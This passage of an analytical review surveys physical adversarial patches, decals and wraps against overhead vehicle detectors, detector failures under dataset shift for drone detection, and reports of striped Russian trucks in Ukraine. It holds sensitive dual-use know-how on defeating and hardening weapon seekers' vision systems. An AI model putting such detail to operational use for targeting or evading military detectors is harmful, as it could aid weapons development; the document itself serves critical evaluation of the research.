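Du and colleagues used random patterns as controls only in the digital tests. In images of the car park, a random pattern lowered the scores by 51 per cent and the computed one lowered them by 88 per cent. The printed computed pattern lowered the white car's scores by 25 per cent, which is less than the random pattern did on screen. A printed random pattern might have done much less than a pasted one, but Du and colleagues didn't print one, so they can't say how much of the physical effect came from the computation.

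Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of them at the RAND Corporation, reached the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. A drone, flying mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), recorded 22 video sequences of a Jeep driving around a desert property in California. The researchers placed adversarial patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, and tested them against four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. They found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

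The same patches had worked digitally. On drone footage of a military Humvee, a small patch cut the mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the version trained on such footage from 0.71 to 0.14, and a large one cut it to 0.02, while random patches left it at 0.71. Recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, hardly moved, going from 0.77 without a patch to 0.74 and 0.73 with the computed ones. So the detector was still finding the Humvee, but it was also reporting many objects that weren't there, which lowered its precision. On aerial photographs of cars, by contrast, a differently trained version found almost nothing when the large patch was used.

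A pattern that mainly creates false detections raises a seeker's risk of a false lock rather than a missed one. The Jeep experiment is therefore a weaker test of concealment. Hartnett and colleagues point out that attaching such a patch to a vehicle is not a practical way to hide it, since even a patch that suppressed the Jeep would have put several false objects in its place. They attached it because that made it convenient to film many backgrounds.

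They then looked for the cause of the failure. Close-up phone pictures of the prints produced false detections, and patches pasted digitally into the desert images worked too, so neither the patterns nor the desert was the cause. Their best explanation is scale. In the satellite images used to compute one of the patches, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 metres across. The printed version was about 1.2 metres across, 40 times smaller. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect.

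This accounts for much of the disagreement with Du and colleagues, who computed patterns at the right size and for the right place to lower the score of the car underneath. Hartnett and colleagues computed their patterns on existing image collections, one of them from an earlier RAND project, and then used the prints in conditions noticeably different from those in the images. Their measure was also coarser, because they checked frames for patches that visibly worked. They could have missed a fall of a quarter in the Jeep's score as long as its box stayed on the screen.

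Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a pattern performs poorly when its designer does not know how large it will appear to the camera. They conjecture that even an attacker with far greater resources would struggle across a wide range of conditions.

### A decal and a full wrap on scale models

The two experiments from 2026 used model cars, and they disagree as well.

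Shrestha and colleagues tested how well an attack works when the pattern has to be something a person could make. They restricted their decal to colours that their own printer could reproduce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart. They limited it to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle, removed detail too fine for a camera to pick up from the air, and kept it similar to an ordinary cargo marking. They computed the decal in a simulated city against two models, a detector called RetinaNet and a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They then tested it on eleven models in total, using 2,534 images of three vehicles that they had not used in the computation.

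The decal had little effect on the four detectors. Of the vehicles each detector had found without the decal, it missed between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent with the computed decal in place, and between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent with an ordinary marking of the same size. The ordinary marking produced between about a third and nine tenths of the loss seen with the computed decal, depending on the detector. The largest difference between the two losses for any detector was 2.6 percentage points. For RetinaNet, which the decal was computed to defeat, the difference was at most 1.9 points.

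Some segmentation models did much worse. DeepLabv3 lost 77 per cent of the vehicles it had found, compared with 17 per cent with the control. But it had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with, so its failures concern a small and possibly unusual subset. Other segmentation models lost almost none. The effect therefore depends heavily on the type of model as well as the decal, and the figure for detectors does not cover every kind of vision system.

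The physical test used a printed decal on two die-cast vehicles, each photographed with and without it from the same position under three kinds of lighting. A small model seen from nearby fills as much of the picture as a full-sized vehicle seen from further away, so each distance could be converted into an equivalent height. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of heights covered by the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

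A run of 21 failures does not prove that the true success rate is zero. Shrestha and colleagues calculate the highest rate at which 21 failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The decal had succeeded in 12.1 per cent of simulated views from nearly overhead, so the print could have worked as well as the simulation and still failed all 21 times. If each photograph were an independent trial, that would happen in about one experiment in 15. The photographs were not quite independent, however, because they came from only seven poses. Treating each pose as one trial raises the upper bound on the success rate to about 0.35, and a run of failures this long would then be unremarkable. Shrestha and colleagues say that they did not detect transfer from simulation to print, and that they would need about a hundred pairs to resolve a rate so low.

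Their one printed success came from the three photographs outside the range, taken from the closest position, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. They also cite two earlier papers, the Jeep experiment by Hartnett and colleagues and a paper by Woo and Lee, as independent support for a gap between simulation and print. Woo and Lee's table of physical results is credited to Du and colleagues and repeats their figures and total frame counts, so it adds no new physical evidence. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the printed patterns lowered the scores.

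Liu and colleagues printed their whole-surface texture, applied it to a factory-made 1:18 model car and photographed the car from various angles and distances. The success rate was 65.7 per cent on the four attacked detectors, 72.8 per cent on unseen convolutional networks and 70.6 per cent on unseen vision transformers, all 9 to 11 percentage points below the simulated rates. They attribute the drop to differences between the simulator's scenes and the places where they took the photographs. In describing the physical test, they don't report how many photographs the percentages are based on, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They also don't report a success rate for a wrap of the same size with an uncomputed pattern.

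| Printed test | Target and camera | Detectors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three real cars, from 40 m and 60 m up | The one attacked | Average score down 25 to 80 per cent |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Real Jeep, mostly from about 120 m up | Four, both attacked and unseen | No frame in which the patch worked |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model vehicles, equivalent to 21 to 49 m up | The one attacked | No success in 21 pairs |
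| Liu and colleagues | One model car, varied angles and distances | Four attacked, others unseen | 66 per cent on attacked, 71 to 73 on unseen |

### Why the two scale-model results differ

Knowledge of the model does not explain the difference in results, since it should have favoured Shrestha and colleagues. They tested the print on a detector that they had attacked directly, but the print failed in all 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights. Liu and colleagues had a success rate above 70 per cent on detectors that they had not attacked.

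How much of the vehicle the pattern covers probably matters most. A decal covers one panel and leaves the bonnet, windows and outline unchanged, so a detector can still use them. On the segmentation model they examined most closely, Shrestha and colleagues found that the decal removed 11.1 per cent of the vehicle's visible pixels under its own area and only 1.9 per cent elsewhere. A full wrap covers almost every painted surface. Whether or not its pattern is computed, it makes the car look unlike any in the detector's training images, and the earlier evidence on texture suggests that this alone could considerably impair detection. The missing control therefore matters more for a wrap than for a decal. The ordinary marking in the decal study fooled the detectors less than 5 per cent of the time, but a loud, uncomputed wrap might fool them much more often. Without a test of one, we can't tell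 how much of the 66 to 73 per cent is due to the computed pattern and how much to the car's unfamiliar appearance.

The requirement that the decal look ordinary also made it much less effective. In one matched comparison in simulation, imposing all of the practical constraints on a smaller decal cut its success rate against the segmentation model from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not require their wrap to pass for a normal marking. Colour limits alone don't explain the difference, though. When Shrestha and colleagues compared decals in their printer's colours with decals in a standard set of digital colours, the printer's colours did better against some models and worse against others, including two of the four detectors.

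Distance and angle differ too. Liu and colleagues computed their wrap for cameras 5 to 40 metres away, at heights from level with the car to 50 degrees above it. The decal was designed for cameras looking almost straight down from 20 to 60 metres. In simulation, the decal's success rate on the segmentation model fell from 69 per cent below 30 metres to under 4 per cent above 50, and from 29 per cent in views within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The only success with a printed pattern also came at the shortest range. From further away, the pattern covers fewer pixels in the image, and the detail that the computation relied on blurs together.

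The two groups also counted detector failures differently. Shrestha and colleagues counted a failure only if the detector had found the same vehicle in the matching picture without the decal. Liu and colleagues counted any score below 50 per cent for the camouflaged car as a success, which could include pictures where the detector would have missed the plain car anyway. Their examples show high scores for the plain car, so this may not have raised their success rate much, but the size of the effect is unknown.

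The two results are compatible. A printed wrap can probably defeat ordinary research detectors at short range, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the test had no control. A small, plausible-looking decal seen from tens of metres above has little effect on the detectors tried so far. Both tests used small, stationary scale models. These can match the size of a real object in the picture, but not the way full-sized paint reflects sunlight, or the effects of camera vibration and the air between an aircraft and its target.

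### Transfer to a model the attacker has not seen

The black-box figures, which are the most relevant to a secret seeker, vary widely. Patterns computed against a single model usually lose much of their effect on other models. Du and colleagues note, in reviewing earlier work on patterns that hide people, that those computed against YOLOv2 did poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. Liu and colleagues found the same when they tested textures computed against one model on detectors of very different design.

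Shrestha and colleagues measured more cleanly how much of a decal's effect is lost on a model it was not computed against. Two of their segmentation models share a decoder but have different networks feeding it. A decal had a net success rate of 15.2 per cent on the model it was computed against and 3.2 per cent on the other, so changing one component removed about four fifths of the effect.

The wrap from Liu and colleagues seems to break this pattern, with higher success on unseen detectors than on attacked ones. Part of the reason may be that some detectors are easier to fool than others, whichever one an attack targets. Liu and colleagues also used the unseen detectors when choosing which ones to attack. They compared how every detector in a pool responded to changes in the image, picked four to attack, and kept the rest as the unseen ones. Somebody attacking a weapon could not include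 its network in such a comparison. All of the detectors were research models, and a military detector trained on different images, with a different sensor, may have less in common with them than they have with one another. The printed wrap is good evidence that attacks can transfer across designs, but its results give a poor estimate of the success rate against a fielded seeker.

They also applied a texture computed for one type of car to a sports car and a minibus without recomputing it, and showed examples in which detectors still fail. This suggests that a pattern can work on more than one body shape, though selected examples can't show how often it does.

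Failed attacks need the same caution. When Shrestha and colleagues first computed a decal directly against one of the two related models, a fault in the computation held its net success rate to 0.2 per cent, which could have been mistaken for immunity due to the model's design. Fixing the fault raised the rate to 5.6 per cent. That is still low, but it means that a null result may reflect the attacker's skill rather than the model's resistance. The same applies to their detector results and to the Jeep experiment, since an opponent with more time could find an attack that these researchers did not.

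Attackers are also limited by the range of conditions a pattern must cover. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 frames, and the segmentation model failed on all 24. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle, height and position made the model fail on 42 per cent of the same frames, and on only 58 per cent even without the printing constraints. A pattern on a real aircraft would have to work from every approach, because its owner can't know which direction the interceptor will come from.

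### From parked cars to an aircraft in flight

The physical tests described here all used cars, and the older studies used overhead images of aircraft. None of the studies used footage of an aircraft in flight taken from another aircraft closing on it. Some features of that situation could make the patterns more effective, and others could make them less effective.

The number of pixels an object spans is its length times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With the 711-pixel focal length that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, an aircraft 2.5 metres across spans about 4 pixels at 500 metres, 18 at 100 metres and 89 at 20 metres. An interceptor closing at 50 metres per second goes from 500 to 20 metres in just under ten seconds. For much of that time the camera can't resolve a complex pattern, and the surface blurs into a few average colours. The effect on the detector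 is then close to that of ordinary repainting, for which the evidence on natural shift is the better guide.

Later in the approach the pattern becomes visible, but by then the system may already have a lock. Tracking software tolerates a few missed frames, so a pattern that starts to work at 50 metres could lower the score in a photograph without breaking an existing lock. None of these experiments tested whether a pattern would break a lock. They scored frames one at a time, and averages over single frames conceal the runs of misses that a fixed pattern would tend to cause. Woo and Lee mention work from 2024 that extends printed patterns to tracking software, and they suggest checking for odd changes between frames as a defence, but they also measured only single frames.

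The background also differs. A car in an overhead picture sits among roads, shadows and other cars, while an aircraft seen from below or from the same height is often a dark or light shape against a plain sky. A detector may therefore rely more on the aircraft's outline than on its surface. Paint does not change the outline, so in that case results from cars would overstate the effect of painted patterns on aircraft detection. But the sky also lacks the other cues that help a detector find a car, such as a parking bay, so the surface could matter more. Measurements would be needed to determine which effect is larger.

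These experiments also did not test the effects of motion. The simulated camera in the decal study did not move, so its images have no motion blur, and the printed tests on model cars photographed stationary objects. The motion of two aircraft turning and vibrating at high speed would blur fine detail, which would probably make a computed pattern less effective, but it would also blur the detector's view of everything else.

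## Experiments with unfamiliar aircraft, sensors and scenes

Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Researchers study the effect of this natural shift by training a detector on one set of images and testing it on another, which a different team recorded with its own camera, at its own site and often with other aircraft.

### What the scores measure

The miss rate is the share of real targets that the detector fails to report:

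miss rate = missed targets / (missed targets + found targets)

The false discovery rate is the share of the detector's reports that are wrong. A detector that finds 60 of 100 drones and also reports 15 things that aren't drones has a miss rate of 0.40 and a false discovery rate of 15/75, or 0.20. Both rates depend on the confidence threshold.

Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. Experimenters measure recall (the share of real targets found) and precision (the share of detections that are correct) as they lower the threshold. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Because mAP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, a detector that gives every real drone 0.2 and every other object 0.1 has a perfect mAP of 1, even though it misses every drone at a threshold of 0.25.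 A seeker has to work at some threshold, so the miss rate at that threshold is more relevant to whether it locks on.

The experimenter also needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a drone is 8 pixels across and the predicted box is the right size but 2 pixels off in both directions, the IoU is 0.39. The same error on a drone 80 pixels across gives 0.91. Small errors on distant drones can therefore fail a strict threshold, so some studies also report mAP with a lenient threshold of 0.25.

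### A cross-dataset test with thermal cameras

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, ran such a test at the German Aerospace Center. They used three public datasets of drones filmed with thermal cameras, which record the heat objects give off. CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames, filmed from rotating platforms and from cameras on drones over varied landscapes. Hamburg2 has about 66,000 frames, which two cameras recorded side by side at a harbour and a university campus. LRDDv3 has about 30,000, filmed from the air at ranges up to 200 metres, and is the closest of the three to an interceptor's view.

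Lenhard and colleagues trained the same network, YOLOv8l, from scratch on each dataset and tested it on held-out recordings from all of them. These are the mAP scores at the lenient limit, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

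Four detectors trained on other datasets had a mean score of 0.027 on LRDDv3. Three of them were trained on Hamburg2 (one on the whole set and one on each camera's data), so the mean represents only two outside sources. The detector trained on CST missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in LRDDv3, and 97.6 per cent of its detections were false.

LRDDv3 shows heat in false colours, while the other two sets use shades of grey. Lenhard and colleagues think this difference may have contributed to the collapse, but they could not separate its effect from those of viewing geometry and scenery, which also differed. If the colours were the main cause, the collapse is hardly evidence about unfamiliar aircraft.

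The detector trained on LRDDv3 did much better on other datasets. It beat the Hamburg2 detector on Hamburg2 with little more than a third as many training frames, though the Hamburg2 detector also faced a new place, since it was trained on the harbour and tested on the campus. When predicted boxes had to match the labels more closely, the order reversed, and the LRDDv3 detector scored 0.358 against the Hamburg2 detector's 0.495. This was partly because the teams that labelled the datasets drew boxes differently, some tightly around the body and others with room for arms and propellers. Part of any cross-dataset drop comes from this kind of disagreement between labellers, which wouldn't matter much for a weapon.

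Hamburg2 comes close to a test in which only the camera changes, because its two cameras filmed the same flights at the same time, though with different viewpoints and fields of view. A detector trained on images from the InfraTec camera scored 0.614 on images from the FLIR camera, close to the 0.625 of the detector trained on FLIR images. The FLIR detector scored 0.459 on InfraTec images, a third lower than the InfraTec detector's 0.690, although none of the drones were new. In one FLIR sequence the contrast shifted abruptly, apparently because the camera had readjusted it, and the detector lost a drone that stayed visible in the following frames.

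Lenhard and colleagues also trained and tested seven networks on CST, four sizes of YOLOv8 and three of the newer YOLO11. Their mAP ranged from 0.648 to 0.759. When the network stayed the same and the training dataset changed, the score on the same test recordings ranged from 0.131 to 0.747, so the training data mattered far more than the network. The comparison is a little uneven because all seven networks were trained on the right dataset. Still, the largest YOLOv8 has nearly fourteen times as many weights as the smallest and scored only 0.09 higher. The smallest YOLO11 tested almost matched the largest YOLOv8 with about a fifth of its weights, which is useful when the onboard computer is small.

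All seven networks missed between 42 and 54 per cent of the drones at a threshold of 0.25. YOLOv8s had the lowest miss rate, but 37 per cent of its detections were false, against 3 to 8 per cent for the others. The network with the best mAP missed 47 per cent. These rates are for single frames. Under the 4-in-5 confirmation rule from the toy example, a detection rate of 0.58 gives a 0.30 chance of lock in one run of five frames if the frames are independent, and 0.58 if they are identical. The misses in CST clustered in particular scenes, so the assumption of independence fits them poorly.

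### Where the thermal detector failed

For YOLOv8l, the background made a very large difference:

| Background | Share of drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water | 12% |
| Sky | 22% |
| Mountains | 51% |
| Jungle | 58% |
| Buildings | 64% |
| Urban areas | 68% |

Scenes with buildings made up 43 per cent of the training frames, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the drones the detector missed there. mAP can also overstate a detector's performance. Over water, the detector's mAP was 0.999, but it missed about one drone in eight.

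Only about 9 per cent of the CST test frames come from sequences with a sky background, so the overall miss rate is probably too high for a seeker that looks up at its target and too low for one that looks down on a city. Even against the sky, the detector missed more than a fifth of the drones.

YOLOv8l missed a smaller share of drones as their size increased, but only up to 32 by 32 pixels. It missed 71 per cent of the drones whose boxes covered less than 8 by 8 pixels, which is smaller than one cell of the finest grid on which the network compares features. It missed 45 per cent of those up to 16 by 16, 34 per cent of those up to 32 by 32, and 69 per cent of those above that size. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the last figure to a lack of examples, because at most 1 per cent of the drones in CST are so large. Five of the seven networks missed a larger share of these drones than of the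 smallest ones.

This kind of gap would be a problem for a weapon closing in on its target. With the simulated camera from the decal study, an aircraft 2.5 metres across is 8 pixels wide at about 220 metres and 32 pixels wide at about 55 metres. The CST detector worked best between those two sizes, and a weapon closing at 50 metres per second would cover that distance in little more than three seconds. Tracking software might hold an existing lock for the rest of the approach, but a detector that had not yet confirmed its target would have little time left to do so.

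When a drone is about as warm as its background, it nearly disappears from a thermal image, an effect called thermal crossover. This affects more than half of the labelled drones in CST, and YOLOv8l missed 65 per cent of those, compared with 38 per cent of the rest.

Some of the false detections would matter more than the misses. The detector consistently labelled aeroplanes as drones, and in one example it did so while missing the real drone in the same picture. Text overlaid by the recording equipment, such as timestamps, also caused false detections. This looks like shortcut learning, since similar text appeared with the drones in the training footage.

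### Visible light, and a confident failure

Detectors that use ordinary cameras have a similar problem. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (Wisniewski, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Freudenmann and colleagues trained a detector on one drone dataset, Drone-vs-Bird, and tested it on another, Anti-UAV, where it scored 54.2 out of 100. In a separate benchmark, a detector of the same design trained and tested on Anti-UAV scored 97.7. Freudenmann and colleagues blamed mosaics and other image faults in Anti-UAV, not its drones, and raised the score to 78.7 by training on altered copies of the images.

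A detector that transfers well to one dataset may not transfer well to another. One that Wisniewski and colleagues trained only on computer-generated images scored 97.0 on one real dataset, but *Securing the Skies*, a survey of the field by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), lists the detector's scores on two others as 49.8 and 67.8.

The best-known case of an overconfident detector is an oral account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included it in its news summary that December. Simpson described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle,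 then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and confident of being right 90 per cent of the time.

Simpson gave round numbers and did not say how many images were used. The 90 per cent could be an average confidence score, or the share of answers that came with a high score. Either way, a score that developers had checked on familiar images would have been badly misleading on the new ones. In his account, the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, and he mentions no change in the missiles themselves, although the anecdote is often told as one about unfamiliar targets. A later article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

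### New types of aircraft, vehicle and drone

Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, tested unfamiliar airframes more directly by keeping the sensor the same and holding back some types of aircraft. They used 57 large radar images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, in which experts had labelled eight aircraft types, coded A to H. They trained detectors with labels for five types and added up to three others in the tests.

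A standard closed-set detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 94 to 97 out of 100 on the known types and zero on the unknown ones in every test. It had no "unknown" label, so it would have scored zero even if it had drawn a box around every new aircraft. The number of new aircraft it labelled as a known type is more useful, and this reached 96 in the first series of tests, when all three new types were present. In some images it ignored the new aircraft, and in one it labelled all of them as type D. These wrong labels do no harm if a seeker only has to find aircraft, but they could lead to a false lock if it has to avoid some types.

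Xiao and colleagues propose a method that learns a typical set of features for each known type and reports an aircraft as unknown when its features are too far from all of them. It cut the 96 forced labels to 59 without reducing the score on known types. Its score on unknown aircraft was low, between 6.5 and 18.4 out of 100 depending on the test, but better than the scores of the alternatives they tried.

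In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the method did worse on new aircraft types that had appeared unlabelled in the training images than on types that were absent altogether. They suspect that the detector had learned to treat the unlabelled aircraft as background. The comparison is loose because the two groups of tests contained different mixtures of images, but the mechanism is plausible, since ordinary training penalises a detector for reporting unlabelled objects. Leaving an aircraft unlabelled in training images may therefore make a missed lock on that type more likely.

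Later open-set work has turned to drones and to signals other than images. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) requires a classifier to name known drones from their radio transmissions and reject all others as unknown. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) sets a similar task using the small frequency changes that moving parts such as rotors add to a radar echo, and also tries to sort the rejected drones into types. A radio signature comes from the transmitter, so a radio classifier might mistake a new airframe with a known transmitter for a known drone. These studies therefore can't replace a test with images.

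For images, the nearest equivalent to a modified airframe comes from road traffic. Delazeri, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition*, used nearly 25,000 traffic pictures from the military police of Paraná, Brazil. They trained simple classifiers to sort vehicles into 14 types, such as car or motorcycle, using features from large pretrained networks. They then tested the classifiers on 200 pictures from a similar surveillance system, showing vehicle models that were missing from the training set but belonged to the same 14 types.

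With the best network, DINOv3, accuracy averaged over the types fell from 97.7 to 89.6 per cent, so errors more than quadrupled. With Depth Anything v2, which was trained to estimate depth, it fell from 95.0 to 84.6 per cent. Depth Anything v2 did not classify unfamiliar vehicles better, although Delazeri and colleagues had thought that a network that better represents three-dimensional form might do so. In the ordinary test it was less sensitive to the viewing angle, but it also labelled a third of the minibuses as buses, which have the same boxy shape.

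This failure is much milder than the collapse between thermal datasets, and it is probably a better guide to the effect of a new variant of a familiar design when little else changes. But 200 pictures leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and some of the 14 types can have only a few pictures. The "new" cars may also have appeared in the networks' pretraining images, which is less likely for a newly built military drone. The classifier only had to name a vehicle in a picture, while a seeker's detector first has to find it.

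Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, used microphones to detect drones. A seeker would not do that, but their test handles the detection threshold better than most camera studies do. They set the threshold so that the detector raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of one-second stretches of background sound, then kept it fixed. This matters because a detector can appear to cope with new drones simply by reporting more of everything.

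At that setting, a detector trained from scratch found drones in 86.0 per cent of the segments recorded with familiar equipment and 70.1 per cent of those from other collections, which had different microphones and sites and at least some different drones. Pretraining and more varied training sounds raised the rate on the other collections to 82.5 per cent. On two of these five collections, every version of the detector found more than 98 per cent, but on the hardest, which includes sound from web videos, the version trained from scratch found 16.6 per cent.

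The false-alarm rate stayed near 1 per cent on traffic noise and roughly doubled on a collection of everyday sounds. Washing machines, chainsaws and insects each set off the most heavily trained detector in 14 to 17 per cent of segments. Even a 1 per cent rate means about 36 segments falsely flagged an hour.

### Separating the airframe from everything else

These tests differ in what changed between training and testing, and few of them changed only one thing.

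| Test | Sensor | Place or viewing angle | Aircraft, vehicle or drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhard and colleagues, between datasets | Changed | Changed | Not controlled |
| Lenhard and colleagues, FLIR and InfraTec | Changed | Nearly the same | Same |
| Air Force account | Changed | Changed | No reported change of type |
| Xiao and colleagues | Same | Similar | New types |
| Delazeri and colleagues | Similar | Similar | New models of known types |
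| Reuter and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Partly new |

The largest performance drops come from tests in which several things changed together, so it is unclear how much of them an unfamiliar airframe caused. Xiao and colleagues and Delazeri and colleagues isolated the effect of a new aircraft type fairly well. But neither group reports how a model trained on the new types performs on the same pictures, so some of the drop could come from the pictures being harder.

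A leave-one-airframe-out test would supply the reference. Suppose that a team films eight airframes in the same plain paint, with the same cameras, at the same sites and over the same range of distances and angles. It trains one detector on all eight, and eight more with a different airframe left out each time, adding extra frames of the other seven to keep the training sets equal in size. It then tests both kinds of detector on the same new footage of each airframe *k* and calculates

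drop for *k* = *R*_k(all eight) − *R*_k(all except *k*)

where *R*_k is the share of frames in which the detector finds the airframe. The team sets every detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, as Reuter and colleagues did. Camera, weather and background are identical on both sides of the subtraction, so what remains is the cost of never having trained on that shape. Because a close relative in the training set could hide this cost, the team should also leave out whole families of similar airframes. Repainting the airframes and leaving out one colour at a time would measure the effect of paint in the same way.

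The test footage must come from flights that no detector trained on. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) shows why, using DroneRF, a public dataset of drone radio signals. When pieces of the same recording could end up in both the training and test sets, a classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 at telling two drones apart. When the researchers held out whole recordings, its score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the recordings instead of the drones, and a detector trained on video could make the same mistake.

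The precision of the result depends on the number of airframes much more than on the number of frames. Suppose the eight drops average 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 12. The 95 per cent interval for the average then runs from about 0 to 20 points. But a developer who is worried about the next design, as Ukrainian developers had reason to be before Russia's Geran-5 attack drone appeared, needs the range for one new airframe:

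10 ± 2.36 × 12 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 10 ± 30

The range runs from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 40, and filming ten times as much footage of the same eight airframes would hardly narrow it. It is based on the assumption that the next design resembles a random draw from the same population as the first eight, which may be optimistic.

The same rotation can measure false locks. The team leaves one kind of light aircraft out of the examples the detector should reject, and counts how often the detector reports that aircraft as an attack drone.

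A brief search found no published test of this design for camera detectors of drones, though it could easily have missed one. Freudenmann and colleagues collected a test set of unseen drone types from the internet, but internet pictures also change the camera and the scene. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) trains a network on some categories of aircraft in satellite radar images and tests it on others, but the network marks structural points on an aircraft and does not have to find the aircraft in a wider scene. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024), which detects drones by radio, leaves drones outside the training set to future work.

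The public datasets may be part of the reason. Of the 22 that Dong and colleagues list, ten contain a single type of target, which leaves no other type to hold out. Some of the others may also be unsuitable, because the survey's "type" may mean a model of drone in one dataset and a broad class of object in another. A team could film the airframes itself or render them. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that adding a drone to a synthetic dataset takes only a 3D model. Rendered images would make the matching almost perfect, but the team would then have to show that the measured drop also occurs with real cameras.

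## Evidence from the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is where learned seekers have most visibly encountered targets that look different from their training footage. Controlled comparisons aren't possible there, because Russian vehicles and drones change in several ways at once. The armed forces and companies that know how their weapons responded also mostly keep that information to themselves. Most of the public discussion concerns striped paint on Russian trucks, the video collections that Ukrainian developers train on, and a new Russian drone called the Geran-5.

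### Stripes on Russian trucks

In June 2026, pictures circulated of Russian military trucks painted with black and white stripes. Ukraine was then increasing its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with an American-made drone called the Hornet. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing the British newspaper The Telegraph, says that the pictures came from Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels and showed KamAZ trucks carrying supplies and troops.

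RFE/RL quotes experts on the purpose of the paint, but no Russian officer. The claim that the stripes are meant to confuse computer vision is therefore an inference from their timing and their likeness to naval dazzle paint. The inference is reasonable, though a unit might also paint its trucks this way to copy another unit.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles out of distribution, an explanation that most later coverage repeats. RFE/RL suggests forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks many Russian vehicles as obvious cues that a classifier might have learned. Humphreys added that a person easily sees through the disguise, and that any one paint scheme would work only briefly, because developers would retrain and the painters could then change the scheme. A later picture showed a truck with a swirling pattern instead of stripes,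 which may mean that this cycle had begun, or equally that two crews chose different patterns.

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology hub, replied that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting too. Its spokesman had "no comment on the specifics". The reply is consistent with either a paint scheme that caused serious trouble for a fortnight or one that never caused any. Brave1 promotes the systems in question and has good reason not to tell Russia whether the paint worked.

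Humphreys has no such stake in the weapons, but he was explaining a mechanism and gave no trial data. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from his UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, states that experts "confirm" that zebra patterns can mislead optical systems, whereas RFE/RL wrote only that the patterns "may be able to". The page repeats RFE/RL's quotations and adds no measurements, so the two count as one source.

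Ukrainian commentators were much more skeptical. UNIAN cites analysts who say that navies used dazzle paint against optical rangefinders, that it worked only for large ships at long distances, and that it makes practically no sense against machine vision, which works on entirely different principles. But Humphreys doesn't argue that the stripes disguise a truck's speed or course, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar surface without being deceived the way a gunner was. The analysts are right that the naval record is not evidence either way.

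The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which Vesti.bg also quotes, has a better objection. It says the paint on a striped truck will probably have little effect on a drone operator beyond a psychological one, and an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice it. The strength of this objection depends on what the software does before the operator decides. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator selects a specific object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then strikes it. Brave1 says a human always authorises the strike. If both descriptions are right, paint could affect whether the software flags a truck, but the operator can still find the truck by eye, and stripes might even make it easier to notice.

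A search of news coverage up to the start of December 2026 found no public measurement of how the paint affected any detector. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many painted and plain trucks came into view on the same roads and what share of each the software flagged. Published strike counts do not include this. Vesti.bg reports that the open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, and that strikes in this zone quadrupled between February and May. These figures leave out the trucks that drones flew past, and a fall in June could have come from bad weather, fewer drones or emptier roads.

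The striped trucks are good evidence that someone on the Russian side thought changing their appearance was worthwhile, but not of how much effect the change had. Laboratory results do not fill this gap, because the closest experiment, the wrapped model car, did not compare its pattern with a loud one chosen by eye, like those on the trucks.

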